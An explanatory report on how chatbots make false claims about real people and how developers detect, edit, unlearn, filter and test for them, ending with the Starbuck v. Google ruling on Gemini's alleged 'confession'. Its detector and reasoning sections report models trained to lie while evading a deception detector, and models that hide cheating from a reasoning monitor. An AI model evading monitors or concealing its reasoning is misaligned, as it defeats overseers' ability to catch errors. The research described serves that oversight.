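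Simhi and colleagues had some success with steering when the model already had the right answer. They identified questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but wrongly after a change to the prompt. Steering reduced these errors by up to 22%. For questions that the model consistently got wrong, the improvement was less than 8%. One would expect this difference, because steering can help a model use a fact it has stored but can't supply one it never learned. For facts about people the model doesn't recognize, it makes more sense to steer it towards refusal, as Brzezinka did with a familiarity direction in Gemma.

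### Using a detector as a training reward

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for correcting its own errors, but this requires a way to evaluate the corrections. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes for this. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B.

The system uses one probe to find each checkable claim in an answer and a second to estimate whether the claim is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and training reinforces those with high scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for training all four probes. Using the probes for evaluation cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, whereas using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

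The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model writing more accurate answers unaided, while 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves, and 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the chatbot. Adding the same monitoring to the original model, without the extra training, reduced false claims by about 31%.

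The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and the model corrected or properly retracted 58% of those. About 85% of the alarms were correct, compared with 8% in the example above. The questions called for as many specific details as possible, so false claims were probably much more common than 1 in 100. The other 15% of alarms were for claims that Gemini labeled true, and the model may have retracted some of these unnecessarily.

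When the model answered unaided, it made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so training did not make it avoid specifics. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini graded both the training examples and the final answers, so any consistent errors it made could have affected both, though the researchers also checked results by hand.

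*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers that a model writes from retrieved pages.

### Can a model learn to evade its detector?

A model rewarded for low scores on a detector can succeed by making fewer false claims or by making false claims that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a detector for deliberate deception. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught lost 1 point, and a lie that it missed earned 2. Under some conditions, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. The models became honest when the detector caught enough lies, or when training strongly penalised changes from the original model. With realistic detectors, models lied less than 25% of the time when they were trained on a fixed set of answers instead of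 trying out new ones.

The reward for undetected lies gave the model a stronger incentive than usual to evade detection, and the false answers contradicted the prompt, which is different from being mistaken about the world. Prasad and colleagues found no comparable failure. During training, they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not raise its score just by changing its own activations. After training, the probes worked equally well for selecting corrections whether they read activations from the frozen copy or the trained model. The researchers warn that longer training might still lead to evasion.

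*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that detects unnecessary reasoning after a model has settled on an answer. After training, the probe still perfectly separated necessary from unnecessary reasoning. *Honesty Is a Race* cites work in which a probe stayed largely reliable even though training used its score, as long as training did not work backwards through the probe to find changes in activations that would lower the score. It also cites an experiment by Nabi (2026) in which the direction that carried the signal moved during training. A newly trained probe worked as well as before, but an old one may gradually lose accuracy. Developers can check for this by comparing the probe's scores with new, independently checked labels.

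### Do chatbots already use these detectors?

None of these studies reports that a developer runs a hallucination probe in a public chatbot. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues considered their probe too unreliable for production, and Prasad and colleagues demonstrated theirs on an open research model. Cundy and Gleave note that some developers already use monitors during training, but the monitor in their example reads a model's written reasoning, not its activations. A company could run a hallucination probe without announcing it, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none does.

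## Why do false claims return after a complaint?

A false accusation can return after a complaint because the model can generate it again whenever a question makes it likely. A newspaper can take down an online article, but a chatbot's developer usually has no stored sentence to delete. Deleting the conversation in which the accusation appeared removes one copy and doesn't change the model's weights.

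A correction can therefore fail in several ways. The developer may have made the claim rarer without eliminating it. The fix may work for "Who is Brian Hood?" but not for the same question in Spanish, or for one that describes Hood without naming him. If the claim came from misread web pages, the software may retrieve and misread them again. A new model trained on similar text may also repeat an error that its predecessor had stopped making. Conversely, a newer version may drop a false claim for reasons unrelated to any complaint.

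### Robby Starbuck's complaints to Meta

Robby Starbuck, the activist who later sued Google, kept a detailed record of one failed correction. His Delaware complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Starbuck, 2025), reproduces answers the chatbot Meta AI gave over almost nine months. The case settled before any court tested his allegations.

On 5 August 2024, an X user posted a Meta AI answer that placed Starbuck at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day and has never been charged with a crime. He tagged Meta's executives in a post within hours, and his lawyer sent the company a letter with screenshots.

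| Date | False claims in Meta AI's answers | Meta's response by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | Presence at the riot, an arrest for a misdemeanour | None, as notice arrived that day |
| 8 August 2024 | Filming inside the Capitol, sharing the footage with the FBI | An investigation |
| 12 August 2024 | A misdemeanour charge in 2022 | The investigation continued |
| 4 December 2024 | Presence at the riot "documented on video", a misdemeanour charge | "Enhancements" in August, a new model (Llama 3.2) in September |
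| April 2025, text | "Involvement" in the riot, after a question that did not name him | A block on questions that named him |
| April 2025, voice | A guilty plea to disorderly conduct, promotion of Holocaust denial | The same block, which did not stop the voice feature |

The details varied, but the link between Starbuck and the riot persisted. This fits a model generating new stories from one false association better than a model repeating a memorised sentence. Starbuck attributes the persistence to false information in Meta's training data, but the complaint contains no evidence about that data. Meta's lawyer said other AI tools gave similar answers, and Starbuck suspects they learned the claim from Meta AI's published answers. Once people posted the screenshots online, later models could have learned the claim from them, even if no earlier text contained it.

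Meta's complaints process also didn't suit the problem. Four days after the letter, Facebook support advised Starbuck's lawyer to contact "the party responsible for posting the content". That would make sense for a user's post, but Meta's own software had generated these answers.

By April 2025, when a question named Starbuck, Meta AI's website answered only, "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." Starbuck then asked who had received credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and in its next answer it said he had been involved in the riot. When he asked the voice feature whether he was fit to be around children, it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

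Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly, saying that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem" (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). This supports Starbuck's account that the first correction failed, but does not show why. In a joint statement, Starbuck and Meta promised to work together to "minimize the risk" of hallucinations (Fox Business, *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*).

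### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to alter one fact. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. It treats $W$, the second weight matrix of one MLP, as a memory that maps a vector $k$ representing a name to a vector $Wk$ carrying information about the named person.

To correct Hood's role in the Securency affair, an engineer would first find $k$ by averaging the MLP's activity at the end of his name across several texts. The engineer would then search for an output $v$ that makes the model continue with "whistleblower" instead of "defendant". The new matrix is

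$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the name now produces the desired output. $C$ summarises the vectors that the MLP normally receives, and including it keeps the change to other names' outputs small.

The method requires a wrong association and a correct one to replace it, and Hood's case may offer both. For Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the model probably had no stored association between him and a crime, and an engineer can't list every crime it might invent about him. Training the model to decline questions about him would make more sense.

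ROME edits also work in only one direction. An edit to what follows Hood's name may not change the answer to "Who went to prison over the Securency affair?" In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether an edit also changes related facts. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Across about 5,000 edits, the editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit that replaced "convicted" with "acquitted" might therefore leave an invented prison sentence in place.

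Early tests also made editing look more reliable than it is, because many of them gave the model parts of the correct answer while it was generating. When Yang, Sun and colleagues removed this help in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), the success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The methods failed badly after 1,000 successive edits to one model, a number that a company with many complainants could easily reach. Naseem also lists side effects as a limitation of editing.

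In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows engineers which layer to edit. They found almost no relationship between how strongly tracing linked a layer to a fact and how well an edit there worked. Knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing results did. A component can therefore matter for recalling a fact without being the best place to change it.

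More recent work suggests that other ways of locating facts do help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues compared edits to the components that look up facts about a subject with edits to the components that had the largest measured effect on the output. They reported that the first kind held up better when the format of the question changed, and that retraining was less likely to reverse it. The tests used sports facts and other simple associations in open models, so they don't show whether the approach would work for a person's role in a scandal.

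### Removing information from a model

Unlearning methods train a model to stop giving certain information and are designed to preserve its other abilities. One common approach lowers the probability of the unwanted text and rewards normal answers on other subjects. If the model then answers the usual question without the unwanted information, that information may be gone, or other questions may still produce it.

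Several experiments point to the second explanation. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal used ROME and other methods to delete facts from models such as GPT-J. They then looked for traces of the deleted answers in the models' intermediate layers and tried rewording the questions. With a small set of guesses for each question, they recovered the deleted answer up to 38% of the time.

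Further training can also bring information back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts, which can't be inferred from the ones used in retraining.

Even compressing a model can undo unlearning. Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and this rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. These figures are for unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's usefulness.

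Developers routinely retrain and compress their models, and the results from Deeb and Roger and from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could restore a deleted accusation by accident. Ordinary chatbot users can't retrain or compress a commercial model, so the results don't mean that users could easily recover the accusation. But anyone can modify an open model such as Llama, and people who downloaded it before a correction still have the old weights.

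The most thorough remedy is to remove the relevant documents and retrain the model. This works best when the claim came from those documents. If the model assembled the claim from thousands of reports about other people, removing every page that mentions the complainant could make the problem worse, because the model would have fewer correct facts about the complainant.

### Blocking a name

A name filter stops a chatbot from showing certain text but leaves the model unchanged. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt led to "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect. This suggests that the filter checked the output as well as the prompt. An article in the AI Incident Database also describes a hard-coded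 filter that acts on the model's output before it reaches the user.

The same thing happened with Brian Hood, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Willison (2024) noted that several of these people had complained of false claims, and that the block applied only to the ChatGPT apps, not to the API that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. A business using the API could therefore still have received a false claim that the block hid from ChatGPT users.

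ZME Science reported that OpenAI said it was working on a fix and that "David Mayer" worked again in less than a day, but the other names stayed blocked. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a reader had noticed the block on "Brian Hood" about a month after the mayor threatened to sue in 2023. TechSpot reports that OpenAI had agreed to filter out the false claims about him. The filter also blocked true statements, including any about his work as a whistleblower.

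Such a filter matches a string of letters and can't distinguish between people who share a name. The block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name, and it is still unclear which of them it concerned. Brian Hood is a common name too, so a block that protects one man also prevents discussion of every other Brian Hood. A user who wants a summary of a long document may get an error because the name appears once in a list of attendees.

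Refusing to discuss a person can also harm the person the filter is meant to protect. Starbuck objected that Meta AI's refusals would lead users to wonder what he had done to get his name banned. The French data protection authority, CNIL, similarly warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a blacklist may reveal who has objected to the use of their data. CNIL prefers general rules that detect and disguise personal data in outputs that aren't meant to contain it. Such rules suit a system that summarises customer complaints better than a chatbot that people use to ask about specific people, such as mayors and law professors.

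A narrower filter could block only answers that link a particular person to a particular accusation. It would need to recognise paraphrases, translations and pronouns, and to distinguish "Hood was convicted" from "ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood was convicted". A second language model could do this, but it would also make mistakes.

### Correcting answers based on a web search

When a false claim comes from retrieved text, the source may be easier to correct than the model. CNIL distinguishes a model from the system around it, which may add material from a web search or a database. A company can delete an entry from its database without retraining the model. If a news site has confused two people, it can correct its article, and answers can use the corrected version once the search index updates.

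This doesn't help when the sources are accurate, as in the Wolf River and Battle cases. The developer would then have to change which pages the system retrieves, make the model check who each page is about, or stop showing AI answers for those searches.

Blocking searches has the same weakness as blocking names. Blocking only "wolf river electric lawsuit" would have missed the other searches that produced false AI Overviews about the company, and blocking the company's name would have removed accurate summaries too. James Keene, who is also suing Google over AI Overviews, alleges that he had to complain repeatedly.

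Web search can also help correct a false claim that a model has memorized. Starbuck quotes a ChatGPT answer that cited public sources and identified Meta AI as the only source linking him to the riot. But that correction depended on public attention to his dispute. A search would find no such coverage for a private person who complained quietly, and a chatbot that answers without searching may repeat the mistake.

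### The right to correction in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people challenge false claims about themselves without relying on defamation law. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain circumstances. Even a wrong birthday can be enough, because the error does not have to damage anyone's reputation.

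In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority about a wrong birthday generated by ChatGPT. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could neither correct the date nor stop ChatGPT from generating a wrong one. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too.

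Holmen's complaint followed in March 2025, after OpenAI had sent him a template reply. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that noyb accepts that ChatGPT's new web search may make a repeat less likely, but argues that the false information may remain in the model's data. That is possible, but the model may have invented the story without ever storing it as a fact.

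OpenAI gave more detail about its technical limits in a separate Dutch case, in which a person asked for all the personal data about them that the company had used in training. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarises the company's answers. OpenAI said that its training data was not organised by person and had no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about someone. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. Removing someone's email address from future training data would not correct a false claim that a current model generates about them.

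In 2024, a task force of EU data protection authorities took the view that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the law, The Decoder reported. The task force also concluded that OpenAI's efforts to be open with users were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

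CNIL gives developers more flexibility. It considers retraining the most effective remedy but allows output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, if the developer can show that the filters are effective and hard to circumvent. It weighs the cost of retraining against the risk to the individual, and gives false attributions of criminal conduct as an example of harm. By contrast, if a public figure simply wants to be erased from an expensive model, the developer may in principle refuse to retrain it. Developers normally have one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. They can use a filter until the next training run.

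Lawyers also disagree about whether the GDPR covers every hallucination. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that an output's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, ChatGPT's answer about Holmen is likely personal data, because it stated as fact that he had been convicted and sentenced, and it included real details about his family.

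Neither of noyb's complaints has produced a published decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over both because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. The Schrems case reached a complaint-handling unit at the commission in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending that December. The Holmen case was also pending in late November 2026, and the last event noyb had logged was an update from June 2025.

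Italy's authority acted faster, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the decision in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the alleged breaches. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe and "zero survivors". These cases have therefore not established what a developer must do to correct a model, or how it must prove that the correction worked.

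### How to test a correction

Asking the chatbot the original question once or twice proves very little. If a false claim appears in a share $p$ of answers, and the answers are independent, the probability that $n$ answers all miss it is

$$P(\text{no false claim}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a claim appears in 1% of answers, the chance that a sample of 100 answers doesn't include it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The table also gives the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once.

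| Share of answers with the claim | Chance that 100 answers miss it | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Three hundred answers without the false claim are therefore good evidence that the model makes the claim less than about 1% of the time for that prompt. If a million people ask the question, a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 10,000 false accusations.

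Repeating one prompt can't reveal an error that only another prompt produces. Suppose the claim appears in 20% of answers to a question about a person's legal troubles, but never in answers to "Who is he?" A developer could ask the second question 10,000 times and never see the claim. A useful set of prompts would include neutral and leading questions, a description without the name, and follow-up questions like the one that got around Meta's block. Complainants can supply the prompts that produced the claim, and CNIL suggests that developers ask for them. It also recommends testing models with a list of carefully selected prompts, but doesn't say how many.

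Testing ten wordings in three languages on both a text and a voice product makes 60 combinations. At 300 answers each, that is 18,000 answers. Software can generate these and flag any that mention the accusation, and people can then check the flagged answers and a sample of the others. The developer should test with web search both on and off where users have that choice, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the hidden instructions or the search system. The most important languages to test are those spoken where the person is known, so a test for Holmen should include Norwegian.

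The old version needs the same test. If it made the accusation in 12% of answers and the new one makes it in none of 300, the change has very probably reduced the problem for that prompt. If neither version makes the accusation, the test can't show whether the correction worked, because the prompt may never have triggered the error.

A developer can also read the probability the model gives to "convicted" at the relevant point in an answer, without waiting for the model to produce this rare word. The developer can look inside the model to check whether the old accusation still ranks highly in the intermediate layers, as Patil, Hase and Bansal did after their edits. A high rank would be a reason to test again after further training or compression, though it would not prove that the claim will return.

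A chatbot that refuses every question about Starbuck would pass a test that checks only for false claims about him. The test should therefore also check that the chatbot answers ordinary questions about him correctly and can still discuss other people who share his name.

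## Is a chatbot's own explanation evidence?

A chatbot that makes a false accusation will usually produce an answer when a user asks why. Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google relies partly on such answers from Google's AI. One gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him, and another attributed the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias". On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge cited both answers when refusing to dismiss the suit.

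### The accusations and the warnings

According to Starbuck's complaint against Google, in December 2023 Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini, linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and generated arguments for executing Starbuck. Starbuck complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he posted again, and a senior director in Google's AI divisions began following his account. Two days later, Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.

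Starbuck's lawyers sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from the following two months, which the judge's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists in full. They include accusations of sexual assault and a shooting, a claim that Starbuck was convicted of violating a restraining order, and four claims that he took part in the Capitol riot. Starbuck denies all of it, and Google does not contend that any of the outputs are true. The complaint attributes most of the 22 outputs to Google's Gemma models and most of the later ones to Gemini, although Claims Journal (2026) described the ruling as one about Bard.

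The alleged admissions apparently date from 9 September 2025. In response to a user, Gemini wrote that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. It said this was not merely a bug but a bias that Google had engineered to harm people its executives disagreed with politically. It then gave the user count and wrote that Google had ignored Gemini's attempts to flag the problem. Later it added that Google wanted to "silence a vocal critic". The complaint does not reproduce the prompts behind these answers.

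### Why the court accepted the admissions for now

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the facts in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and asks whether the plaintiff could win, without weighing evidence. In Delaware, success only has to be possible, a lower bar than the plausibility US federal courts require. Adams wrote that the opinion implied no agreement with Starbuck's version of events.

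The user count mattered because Starbuck has to show that someone else received the false statements. Google objected that most of the complaint describes an AI that routinely misrepresents the truth about Starbuck, yet Starbuck asks the court to believe this one answer. Adams replied that rejecting the answer would require inferring, in Google's favour, that all of the AI's answers were false. Adams found it at least possible that the AI tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had given the figure without improper manipulation. Adams then inferred that some of those users had received the 22 outputs.

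Two people had also approached Starbuck about false claims from Google's AI, including a woman whose mothers' group had discussed a biography listing assault allegations. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that these people might be hard to identify later, but Adams did not require their names at this stage. Delaware law does not require proof that recipients believed a statement.

The alleged bias mattered for actual malice, which Starbuck has to prove because both sides treat him as a public figure for this motion. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the confession, but Adams declined to assume so. Adams wrote that the capabilities of such a tool are "not yet universally understood", and so would not rule out that Gemini can review its own programming, had learned from it that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. Adams called the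 theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The court had no evidence on whether Gemini understands its own design, and Adams made no finding that it does.

### Disclaimers, notice and damages

Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the outputs, and that the warnings were evidence against malice. Adams could not assess this, because the complaint did not mention the warnings and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit. It was unclear how they were worded, how prominent they were and whether people asking about Starbuck saw them. Adams distinguished *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court had considered such warnings only after discovery. Google also cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

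Neither side had given the court the lawyers' letters. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same 22 claims and reached people who were responsible for policing the AI's outputs and could have acted but did not. The letters predate the 22 outputs, so they could have identified those claims only if Google's AI had already been making them. Google also objected that the letters went to its legal department instead of its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the department had no responsibility for the outputs, since managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort".

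Adams gave some weight to the older posts about Bard too, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a defamatory design. The allegation that the AI invented sources could also support actual malice.

Adams found that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress, including his fear that someone would attack his family, met the damages requirement even under the stricter law of Tennessee, where he lives. The court did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can.

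### Arguments over the admissions

In its motion, Google blamed Starbuck's "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", according to Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025). Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025), an opinion piece critical of Google, quotes the motion's questions about who was at the keyboard, whether they asked leading questions and whether they were testing the system. These questions are fair because a model's output depends heavily on its prompt. Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, called Google's argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming" (Brittain, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*, 2025). Starbuck also has a practical case for discovery, since Google probably has any logs that would answer its questions.

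Starbuck can consistently distrust an AI's statements about his past and believe its statements about Google, since a source may be wrong on one subject and right on another. But independent evidence has to show which statements are reliable, and the complaint gives reasons to doubt them. In 2023, Bard generated a statement that Google had apologised to Starbuck, which according to the complaint never happened. In August 2025, Gemma generated an admission that it had invented allegations of sexual abuse, then a claim that the same fictitious women had complained of workplace mistreatment.

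The complaint seems to date the user count to 9 September but also presents it as current on 22 October, the day Starbuck sued. If the falsehoods continued, as he alleges, the total should have risen in between. The count is also equivalent to one in every 140 of the 400 million monthly users that Pichai had reported for the Gemini app, which would be a lot of people asking about one activist. These points don't rule the figure out, but they suggest it is more likely a guess than a real count.

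When Starbuck sued, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh called the AI's admissions "red herrings". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), he argued that an AI's statements about facts and law are not evidence of what the facts and law are. He took the alleged warnings to Google's executives and lawyers more seriously, because actual malice depends on what the company itself knew.

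In *Can AI Libel You?*, law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) returned to the case six days after the ruling. They discussed the standard for actual malice, the role of discovery, Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules", and whether such suits could reshape AI development or expose companies to a wave of costly litigation. The pleading rules limit how far the ruling reaches, since a court with a stricter test might have been more skeptical of the admissions.

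In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert (2026) also singles out the "sensational" theory of actual malice. In the title, he asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". The value of the confession depends on what inside information Gemini could have had.

### What a model has access to

A model computes its answer from its weights and the text in its prompt. It does not automatically receive records of its conversations with other people or of its developer's meetings. A company can supply this information by adding it to the prompt, including it in the training data or giving the model a tool that searches a database. Neither the complaint nor the opinion describes Google supplying Gemini with such information for its statements about the company.

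| Claim in Gemini's answers | Information needed | How the model could have it |
|---|---|---|
| It tends to invent facts about Starbuck | Its own behaviour | Earlier answers in the conversation, or possibly a learned sense of its own tendencies |
| 2,843,917 users received falsehoods | Usage logs, and a check of which answers were false | Only if someone supplied the figure or access to the logs |
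| Google engineered the bias | Instructions and training decisions | Hidden instructions in the prompt, or documents about its training |
| Google wanted to silence a critic | Emails, meetings or testimony | Only from text that someone had given it |

Better introspection could help with the claim of bias. If training had given Gemini a tendency to defame certain people, the model might be able to describe that tendency, though not who wanted it or why. Better introspection would not help with the user count or Google's motives, because neither is a fact about the model's internal activity.

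### How well models report their internal states

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by checking whether a model could detect a concept he had added to its activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations when a prompt mentioned the word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations during a conversation unrelated to the word. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

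Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 runs without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The ability therefore seems real but unreliable.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had intended to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern representing the word into the model's activations just before that point, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its internal activity, but the intention it described had never existed.

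*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) later also found a 20% success rate, with a much smaller Llama model, but performance collapsed when the question format changed, for instance to multiple choice. The model was better at judging the strength of an injection, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) studied a Qwen model that almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its intermediate layers contained signs of the injection. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to nearly 40%, with few extra false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traced how a Gemma model detects injected concepts. By default, one group of features led the model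 to deny that anything was unusual, and an injected concept suppressed that group. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals, detection rose by 53 percentage points. A model's denial can therefore result more from a trained habit than from a lack of information.

The result most favourable to Starbuck's theory is that models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on examples of risky choices or insecure computer code could later describe themselves as risk-seeking or their code as insecure, even though none of the examples described the behaviour in words. By analogy, a model that Google had trained to defame the company's critics might be able to report that it does so. But these researchers could check the models' answers against what they had trained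 them to do, and no such check exists yet for Gemini's confession.

Models also confess to things they have not done. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged models on correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Newer models may do this less often, but the result shows why the missing prompts matter. If a user had spent the conversation accusing Gemini of political bias, a confession of political bias would have been more likely.

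### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning, like an explanation given afterwards, can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and justified the choice with plausible arguments. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the pattern.

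Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

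Attribution graphs let researchers compare a model's explanation more directly with its computation. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schoolbooks teach. It had learned to explain addition from human texts, which describe a different method from the one it had learned to use. A chatbot's explanation of why it made a false accusation could likewise repeat what people write about AI, such as the claim that technology companies are biased against conservatives.

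Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes about its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but no longer revealed the plan. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same effect could mislead a court, because if a company trained its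 chatbot to stop producing embarrassing confessions, they might disappear whether or not they were true.

Developers can also train models to be candid. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 to add a report on whether it had followed its instructions, with the report rewarded only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing it about 4% of the time. Such reports largely cover conduct that the model can check against the current conversation, which doesn't show how many other people received a false claim.

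### Evidence that could replace an admission

Reviewers could check the user count directly against Google's logs. Suppose the logs contained 50,000 conversations about Starbuck. If reviewers read a random 1,000 and found a false accusation in 80, the estimated total would be 4,000, with a margin of error from about 3,200 to 4,800. Account records would then help them estimate how many users had those conversations and separate Starbuck's own tests from other people's questions, which would answer Google's point about who entered the prompts. The logs would not cover copies of Gemma that people ran on their own computers, and Google may have deleted some older records.

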